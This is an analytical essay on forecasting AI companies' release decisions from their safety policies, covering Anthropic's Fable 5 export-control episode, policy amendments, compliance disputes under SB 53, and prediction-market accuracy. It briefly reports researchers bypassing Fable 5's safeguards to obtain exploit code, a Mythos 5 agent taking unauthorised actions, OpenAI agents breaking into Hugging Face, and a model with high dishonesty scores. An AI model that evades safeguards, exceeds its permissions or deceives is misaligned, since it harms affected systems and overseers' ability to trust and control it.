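The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same. It repeated the demonstration with eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all succeeded. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that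 applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of frontier models.

There was a case for the government's concern. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had decided Mythos 5 was too dangerous for public release. Fable 5 is the same model, so its safety depends on its safeguards, and bypassing them could expose the abilities Anthropic wanted to restrict. Anthropic's tests suggest that the Amazon technique did not expose those abilities, but they don't rule out that a better technique would.

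Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls partly because of this classifier. Its letter of 30 June also cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

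Outsiders would probably have found the order hard to predict. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The order also contrasted sharply with the administration's earlier approach. In May 2025, Commerce had announced that it would withdraw the previous administration's AI export rule because it burdened companies.

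A few signs did suggest that the government might interfere. In February, the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. These signs might have justified raising the estimated chance of interference by a few percentage points. But the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which would have reassured many forecasters.

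The decision also involved fewer people than an outsider might have expected. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). A forecaster who followed the views of the many agencies working on AI could therefore have been tracking views that did not affect the decision.

In the same month that the government intervened over Fable 5, it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Two cases in one month are too few for a useful base rate, but a forecaster can no longer treat the chance of government intervention as zero.

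### How much these causes reduce policy gain

The simple launch formula used earlier assumed that nothing outside the policy could delay a launch. Let *q* be the chance that the policy's own conditions allow the launch on schedule, *c* the chance that the company then holds the model back anyway, and *g* the chance that a government prevents a launch that would otherwise have gone ahead. Then:

P(public access on schedule) = *q*(1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)

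In the earlier example, *q* was 0.88. If *c* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.1, the chance of public access on schedule falls to about 0.63.

The policy also becomes less useful to read. Suppose that it lets a reader work out exactly whether its conditions will be met, which is more than any real policy offers. Someone without the policy knows only the overall chance of release. If both know *c* and *g*, the expected policy gain is:

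Maximum policy gain = *q*(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)]²

With no outside causes, this is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106. With the values above, it falls by roughly half, to about 0.055. The reader still knows whether the policy permits release, but can predict less of the outcome from it.

A release clause specifies when a company has to hold a model back, but it doesn't oblige the company to release anything. A reader who doesn't know *c* and *g* may still treat a missing clause as a promise to release. In this example, the true chance of public access is 0.72 when the policy's conditions are met, so a reader who forecasts 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.28, compared with about 0.20 for someone who forecasts 72%. Anthropic's missing cyber threshold could have misled a reader this way in April.

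Anthropic could reduce *c* by changing its policy. If it added a cyber threshold and described the safeguards it wanted, a decision like the one in April would follow from the text. Reading the policy would then help outsiders predict such decisions, without the company becoming any more or less cautious. The same would be true of the November pause if Anthropic could say in advance how good its misuse classifiers have to be.

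No company can eliminate *g* by changing its policy, because the government makes that decision. A study can partly exclude *g* by treating the company's decision separately from what customers can use later. Under that approach, someone who forecast that Anthropic would release Fable 5 to the public in June was right, and the government's order doesn't count against the policy.

That separation works only when the government acts after the launch. When officials ask a company to restrict a model beforehand, as they did with GPT-5.6, the company's own decision already reflects the request. Anthropic has now promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials may raise concerns while testing a model, and the company may add a safeguard or narrow access without saying why. An outsider who saw only the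 launch could then mistake government influence for the company's own caution.

### Do values and past conduct predict better?

A defender of Anthropic might reply that outsiders could have predicted its decisions from its values and record, though not from its policy's clauses. The company has long presented itself as willing to give up some commercial advantage for safety. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In an October reply to a critic, he listed nine costly decisions the company had made for safety, including the Mythos delay and unusually strict biological safeguards. Someone who knew all this on 29 November could reasonably have given a higher chance of a voluntary pause than someone who had read only the policy.

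Before the November delay, Anthropic had already stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The pause showed that Anthropic would interrupt important work over safety, although no incident prompted the later delay.

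Amodei selected his examples to defend the company, and the full record is less consistent. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A reader who took this as a sign of its intentions would have expected fewer pauses. On 14 August, the company argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed the summer's training pause. The statement and the pause are compatible, because a company can pause without believing it has to, but a forecaster who relied on the statement would have been misled.

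Commercial motives also fit parts of the record. The Next Web points out that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing four days after launching a version of the model it had held back over safety. The new safeguards were also ready, so the timing doesn't show that the listing caused the release. Outsiders could have forecast a June release whether they believed Anthropic acted on its values or only on its commercial interests.

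Broad values are compatible with very different decisions. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic described its goal as bringing advanced AI to as many people as possible, "as quickly and as safely as we can". The company could have cited the same goal to justify launching in April for speed or in September for safety. A forecaster needs to know which of the two the company will favour for a particular model, and its past decisions are better evidence of this than the statement.

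The record of past decisions has to include ordinary releases as well as pauses and restrictions. Anthropic also released Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 to the public between June and November. Counting only the memorable delays would overstate the chance of another. The complete record would suggest that public release is the usual outcome, and that restrictions are more likely when a model has dangerous new abilities and the safeguards for them are untested.

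The record seems more useful for predicting the form of Anthropic's caution than its timing. Anthropic restricted hacking abilities in April, June and September, and each time gave vetted partners more access than the public. A forecaster could reasonably expect the same for its next large advance in hacking. But they could not have predicted from that pattern in October that Anthropic was about to pause general releases, nor could they use it in December to predict when the pause will end.

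## Amendments, compliance and the law

A forecast based on a company's safety policy assumes that the same text will be in force at launch and that the company will follow it. Companies have rewritten their policies days before a launch, and critics have accused several of breaking the policy in force at the time. Laws in California and the European Union now make it riskier to break a published policy, but companies can still rewrite their policies and largely decide how much detail to include.

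### How often the text changes

Anthropic amended its policy eight times between 19 September 2023 and 5 December 2026. The changelog in the current version, which Anthropic keeps at the end of the policy, gives the dates and reasons:

| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument about each model |
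| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Added a weapons threshold and split the research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Reworded the research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
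| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Reworded the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Reworded the research threshold again |

Eight amendments in 1,173 days is about one every 147 days. If they arrived at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next *d* days would be

P(new version within *d* days) = 1 − e^(−*d*/147)

For a launch 60 days away, this gives 0.34, or about one in three.

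That figure is roughly right on average but wrong at almost any particular time, because the amendments cluster. Every 60-day forecast made between 26 December 2025 and 7 July 2026 would have spanned the release of a new version. None made between 8 July and 6 October would have, since Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. The amendments may cluster because a rewrite creates problems that take several smaller amendments to fix. According to Anthropic, it released version 3.1 partly because readers had found unclear wording in version 3.0. But version 2.0 went more than five months without an amendment.

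Most of the amendments were much smaller than a rewrite. Anthropic described version 2.2 as a "minor revision" and said that version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance. If only the rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, are counted, the chance of a new version within 60 days falls to about 10%.

A small edit can still decide a forecast, as the rewording of the novel-weapons threshold did, so it is better to count changes to the clause the forecast depends on. Anthropic added its automated research threshold in October 2024 and changed it four times in the next 781 days. At that rate, the chance of at least one change in a 60-day period is about 26%.

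Outsiders may get no warning when Anthropic changes its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promises only to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect.

### Changes shortly before a launch

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Until then, the only insiders that the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded from its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

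Anthropic argued that the weapons threat in question would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard. Outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4 would otherwise have launched late, on time with better security, or in breach of the policy.

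About seven weeks before the same launch, Anthropic had also dropped, in version 2.1, its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its reason was that dangerous abilities don't "naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The promise would have given forecasters early notice of how Anthropic planned to judge its next generation of models.

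OpenAI replaced its entire framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The new framework removed the trial version's limit on releasing models that scored above "medium" and allowed the company to release models that scored "high" if they had sufficient safeguards.

The release of o3 did not depend on this change, because OpenAI treated no system as High under the new framework until ChatGPT agent that July. The old rule might not have prevented the launch of ChatGPT agent, since its scores already took safeguards into account. But someone who read the old framework on 14 April and predicted that OpenAI would not release its first High system would have been relying on a rule that OpenAI replaced the next day.

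These dates don't show that either company changed its policy to clear the way for a launch. Companies now release models so often that almost any amendment will come shortly before a release. Staff may also notice flaws in a policy only when they have to apply it. The reason for a change matters little to a forecaster, because in either case the text is most likely to change when the company is about to apply it to a new model.

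### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

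The old promise was never absolute. GovAI points out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was firmer than it was.

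Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the change in a post. He argued that under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous slowdown. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*), though he did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable findings as a result. He also argued that the strongest security standards were not currently achievable, so it was unwise to promise to meet them or pause.

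However, Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions without something very much like the old policy. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. This is useful evidence that a policy can change what a company does, although it comes from someone who worked on the policy. It also suggests that policies are a better guide to which safeguards a company will build than to whether it will stop.

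GovAI's two reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest statement of its constraints to a promise it would not keep, and valued the new risk reports and "roadmap" of safety goals. They also thought that if Anthropic saw the problem as one of collective action, it should campaign harder for regulation.

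Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' commitments, is more critical. She argues that the episode fits a July 2024 warning from Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They predicted that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for large training runs would not accept lower returns for safety.

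The critics have a strong point about forecasting. A company is most tempted to withdraw a promise to pause when keeping it would be expensive, which is also when the promise would be most useful to an outsider trying to predict its decisions. But readers who had already discounted the promise, as GovAI's reviewers had, lost little when it disappeared. If Karnofsky was right about the pressure, Anthropic's threshold findings should also become easier to predict from the evidence, though they matter less now that they have fewer consequences.

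Nor did removing the promise mean that Anthropic would never pause. Nine months later it held back new frontier models voluntarily.

### Whether companies followed the text

No reliable figure exists for how often companies keep the commitments in their safety policies. The best-documented cases are disputes, which watchdogs and journalists have more reason to report than kept commitments.

The most important dispute concerns OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. In its system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI's framework links that rating to safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated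 California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI answered that the framework was "ambiguous" and that its system card had clarified the meaning. The company interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and expert judgment.

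Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, two other outside readers, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed with him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the launch. Critics who already suspect a violation don't represent all readers, but their agreement suggests that many outsiders would have expected the safeguards. OpenAI's interpretation in the system card is now a better guide to its next decision than the framework's wording alone.

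After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Outsiders find internal deployment especially hard to check because there may be no launch or system card to examine.

xAI's case is simpler. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the honesty test MASK. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. Gallagher reports the company's explanation that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. She argues that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it works as an agent.

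This was one of the clearest rules any company had published, and an outsider with the test score could easily have applied it. Someone who gave the release a 5% chance based on the rule would have had a Brier score of 0.90. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. xAI may have begun taking the rule seriously, or the score may have fallen for other reasons.

The dispute over Google was about whether an update required new safety tests. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations still applied, and later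 added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. If so, the public had used that model for seven days before Google published its safety results.

Late or missing system cards had caused similar disputes in 2025. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's first release, which it said had been experimental. OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Both companies justified their decisions by how they classified the release, so forecasters who want to know whether a card will appear on launch day should consider how a company labels a model as well as what the model can do.

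In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a set of test tasks without updating its policy, and left some basic techniques out of its evaluations. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded in part by relaxing the rules, for instance by extending the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. So a company's failure to meet a requirement can be an early sign that the requirement will change.

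Anthropic has also met non-binding goals. One goal in its roadmap was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this on 6 October. A forecaster could have used the goal, along with Anthropic's stated "moderate confidence" in reaching it, to predict better testing of safeguards. But the goal concerned research, and meeting it did not require delaying a product.

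The companies released all three of the disputed models, GPT-5.3-Codex, Grok Code Fast 1 and Deep Think, and the disputes were about safeguards, tests or paperwork. A forecaster would have done well at predicting the releases without reading any policy. Predictions that the companies would follow their policies literally would have been least accurate where the wording seemed clearest.

### What the laws require

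California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act largely follows the same model. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

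| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Full framework, with limited redactions | Similar to California | Full framework to regulators, and a public summary where needed |
| Following | Legal duty to comply | Legal duty to comply | Signatories commit to implementing their framework |
| Changing | Allowed, but the company must publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Similar to California | Allowed, with a changelog, and regulators must receive the update |
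| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | Due January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |

California also requires a transparency report at or before the launch of any new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. This should make late system cards less common, though companies can still dispute what counts as a substantial modification. If Deep Think did run on a new model, that dispute would also be a legal one.

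*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can use to check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. The report also notes that Illinois has a similar law.

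The public sees only part of the evidence. While drafting SB 53, legislators removed assessments of models used inside companies from the public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Companies instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

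Neither state directly decides which models are safe enough to release. The New York legislature first passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the law left it out. The EU Code goes further, since signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but the company still makes the initial judgment, much as it does under its own policy.

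### Enforcement so far

Nolan pointed out in February that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could become the first test of SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because companies can choose their own plan and change it as needed, provided they follow it and describe it honestly. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

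The office acted more openly after the Hugging Face incident. At the end of September 2026, it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta also said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

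The investigation concerns a security incident, not a decision to release a model, and a subpoena is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law or its framework. As of early December, California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53. Forecasters therefore have no penalties to help them estimate the risk of breaking a policy, and no ruling on how to read an ambiguous clause.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for these companies. Early in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. An EU fine of 3% of that revenue would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. So the EU's penalties could plausibly affect the timing of a launch, while California's law probably has to work mainly through bad publicity, legal costs and fines for repeated violations.

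The state laws may not last in their present form. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws and did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

### Binding text and thinner text

If companies face worse consequences for breaking their safety policies, they should follow them more often, and reading the policies should improve forecasts. But companies also have a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by publishing separate documents for legal purposes.

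Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, since it defines levels of risk but doesn't commit the company to safeguards for them. She argues that Anthropic's detailed policy isn't legally binding and that the framework, which is binding, is vague. She adds that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

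OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026. OpenAI designed it to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and it serves as the company's official framework in California. OpenAI says the older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The Midas Project's February complaint treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. A similar complaint today would have to start with the newer document.

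The legal documents are broader in some respects, however. By Anthropic's description, its document covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, none of which has a threshold in the current Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's covers harmful manipulation, although the company removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A reader of Anthropic's legal document would at least have known that the company assessed hacking ability, which could have made the restrictions on Mythos less surprising. But predicting them would also have required knowing what Anthropic does when a model reaches a given level of risk.

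A simple calculation shows how the two effects can offset each other. Let *d* be the chance that a policy gives a clear answer about a launch, *m* the chance that the company changes the relevant clause first, and *k* the chance that it follows the clause if it remains in force. The chance that the text gives a clear answer that proves correct because the company followed it is

*d* × (1 − *m*) × *k*

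If *d* is 0.5, *m* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.8, the result is 0.36. If a law raises *k* to 0.95 and nothing else changes, the result rises to about 0.43. But if the company also makes its text vaguer, so that *d* falls to 0.3, the result falls to about 0.26. In this example, the law helps forecasters only if *d* stays above about 0.42.

The law could also raise *m*. Under SB 53, a company that can't meet one of its own requirements can avoid a violation by changing its framework first and publishing its reasons. That makes amending the framework safer than breaking it or relying on a doubtful interpretation. Forecasters would see fewer disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex and more last-minute amendments. They would get a published explanation, but it might arrive up to 30 days after the change.

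Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write them, but doesn't think the regulated companies should either. She points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could set a minimum level of detail, so that companies couldn't reduce their legal risk by making their frameworks vaguer.

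For now, an outsider should read both a company's voluntary policy and its legal one. The voluntary policy usually gives a better idea of what the company plans to do, while the legal one shows which promises it was willing to make enforceable. Regulators may be able to forecast better than outsiders who read both, because they receive information that isn't published. OpenAI's public framework only summarizes the version it prepares under the EU Code, and California receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

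## What outside forecasters have predicted so far

Outsiders have publicly forecast AI companies' risk ratings, releases and pauses, mostly in one survey about OpenAI and a handful of prediction markets about Anthropic. These forecasts are few, and their quality is mixed.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey used a safety policy's own categories. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, before counting any safeguards. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked whether ratings in each area would rise by the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. The research group Epoch AI later reported the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

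| Will OpenAI report this rating by the end of 2025? | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or higher for cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Medium or higher for model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 30% | Yes, but open to dispute | 0.49 |
| High or above for persuasion | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category | – |

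The average score for the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The weapons question worsened the average the most. A model could earn a high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a threat. Many respondents thought that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI believes they were right. But they also underestimated how much models would help beginners. Reading the framework more closely would not have corrected that mistake, because it was about what the models could do.

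Some respondents also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks. They similarly argued that a high score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles, would bring a lab unwelcome scrutiny. The median forecast for the best Cybench score of 2025 was 62%, but the actual best was 82%.

These people were not typical outsiders. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Of the group, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. They had probably thought about OpenAI's framework more than most investors or customers have.

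Smaller groups answered the same questions on Metaculus. In January 2025, six forecasters gave the high weapons rating a 27% chance. By July, with nine forecasters, that had risen to 40%, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). If the answer was yes, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.53 and 0.36. The rise seems small after OpenAI warned in February and June that its models were close to the high level, though some of the nine may not have updated their forecasts. Metaculus users gave the persuasion rating 15%, compared with the survey's 40%, but nobody can tell which group was closer.

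Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran a copy of the cybersecurity question on Metaculus, where ten forecasters reached 90%. That forecast would score an excellent 0.01, but it is undated. OpenAI gave a model the medium rating within three months of the survey's close, so the students may have made their forecast after the answer was public.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, tried to forecast the policy itself. In *Which risk categories and concepts will be explicitly tracked*, they gave each of the framework's four existing categories an 82% to 95% chance of being in the text at the end of 2024. All four were, but OpenAI removed persuasion less than four months later. Because OpenAI had already published the list, traders mostly had to judge whether it would stay the same for a year.

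### Markets on Anthropic's models

A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the answer is yes, so a price of 32 cents implies a probability of about 32%. On 26 March 2026, leaked data revealed the unreleased Mythos model, and Anthropic confirmed that it was in early testing, according to Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026), which archives Polymarket data. The leak led traders to start betting on Mythos. The table gives prices for this question and later ones, with outcomes inferred from event dates where necessary.

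| Question on Polymarket | Date of price (2026) | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class model public by 30 June? | 25 April | 32% | Yes | 0.46 |
| Same | 2 May | 21% | Yes | 0.62 |
| Same | 12 May | 11% | Yes | 0.79 |
| Mythos-class model public by 15 June? | 30 May | 11% | Yes | 0.79 |
| Fable 5 restored by 22 June? | 15 June | 59.5% | No | 0.35 |
| Fable 5 restored by 26 June? | 16 June | 50% | No | 0.25 |
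| Fable 5 restored by 1 July? | 15 June | 78.5% | Yes | 0.05 |
| Same | 23 June | 28% | Yes | 0.52 |
| Same | 24 June | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Next Mythos-class model public by 9 September? | 21 August | 45% | Probably yes | 0.30 if yes |
| Anthropic pauses training by 31 October? | 10 October | 40% | Probably no | 0.16 if no |

The Mythos forecasts got worse as the release approached. Orrery recorded 32% on 25 April, Papermarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* showed 21% a week later, and BetaPoly, another site that copies Polymarket's prices, showed 11% on 12 May. Anthropic released Fable 5 four weeks after that. Some decline was reasonable, since each day without a launch left less time for one. If traders had thought the launch equally likely on every remaining day, the price on 12 May, with 49 of the original 66 days left, would have been

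1 − (1 − 0.32)^(49/66) ≈ 0.25

So they had also become more pessimistic. On 30 May, Orrery still had the chance of a release by 15 June at about 11%.

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Someone who took that as a promise to release would have forecast more accurately than the market in May, but only by luck, because the release depended on new safeguards that the policy didn't require.

CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) shows that on 15 June, after the government order took Fable 5 offline, traders thought it would more likely than not return within a week. It came back on 1 July. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) came much closer around 20 June, with a median return date of 2 July. FutureSearch reasoned that relations between Anthropic and the government were improving, and that restoring American access was easier than settling the dispute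 over foreign users, but the government lifted the controls for everyone. The forecast depended far more on politics than on Anthropic's safety policy.

In early July, traders also gave a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?* This is a rough market estimate of *g*, the chance that a government blocks a launch. If Anthropic made four public launches in the rest of the year, each with the same risk, 31% overall would mean about 9% per launch. The estimate deserves little weight because only about $10,000 had been traded and the contract doesn't settle until 31 December.

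The market price for a training pause comes from a Polymarket post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic is not known to have paused training in October, though a similar bet with a later deadline might have paid off when the company delayed its next pretraining run.

Astra's launch would have been a better test of a release clause than any of these, but there seems to be no recorded market price or survey forecast for it. When OpenAI announced the Critical finding, it wrote that it had reached that conclusion "last night", so forecasters had little time to prepare a question about it. But they had 27 days to forecast the release.

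### When the wording decides the answer

Forecasters can correctly predict a company's decision and still lose a bet because of how the question resolves. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners. But the resolution rules that Orrery reproduces also counted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class", and Fable 5, a more restricted version released to the public, qualified. A trader who bet against a release because they correctly expected Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 from the public would have lost.

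The contracts on restoring access could resolve differently, even though they concern the same order, because their conditions differ. Orrery lists a requirement of public access in the United States for Fable 5, with closed tests excluded, but access for a single partner was enough for Mythos 5. When the government allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, that could settle the Mythos contract while leaving the Fable one open. The Mythos contract's description, as copied by Orrery, also wrongly dated that model's limited release to April, when Anthropic released the earlier Mythos Preview.

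Catalogues of prediction markets also introduce errors. A June 2026 record of a market on the rival exchange Kalshi is titled *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?*, but that deadline had passed before the leak. Anyone compiling forecasts would need the exchange's original rules to know what traders were betting on.

On Polymarket, a user proposes an answer, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote if someone disputes it. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* explains that disputes often arise when the rules are broad or don't address the situation and the proposer treats preliminary information as final. System cards could cause the same kind of dispute because companies sometimes amend them after launch, as OpenAI did with Astra's.

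The survey's weapons question shows how much a resolution can change a score. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues planned to mark it ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework tracked biological and chemical risks differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, which was also doubtful because OpenAI's first High finding in biology was only precautionary. With that resolution, the median forecasts had an average score of 0.26, no better than a coin toss. The average would have been 0.14 if the organisers had excluded the question and 0.12 if they had resolved it as no, and either score would have made the same forecasts look fairly good.

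### The jump before Fable 5 returned

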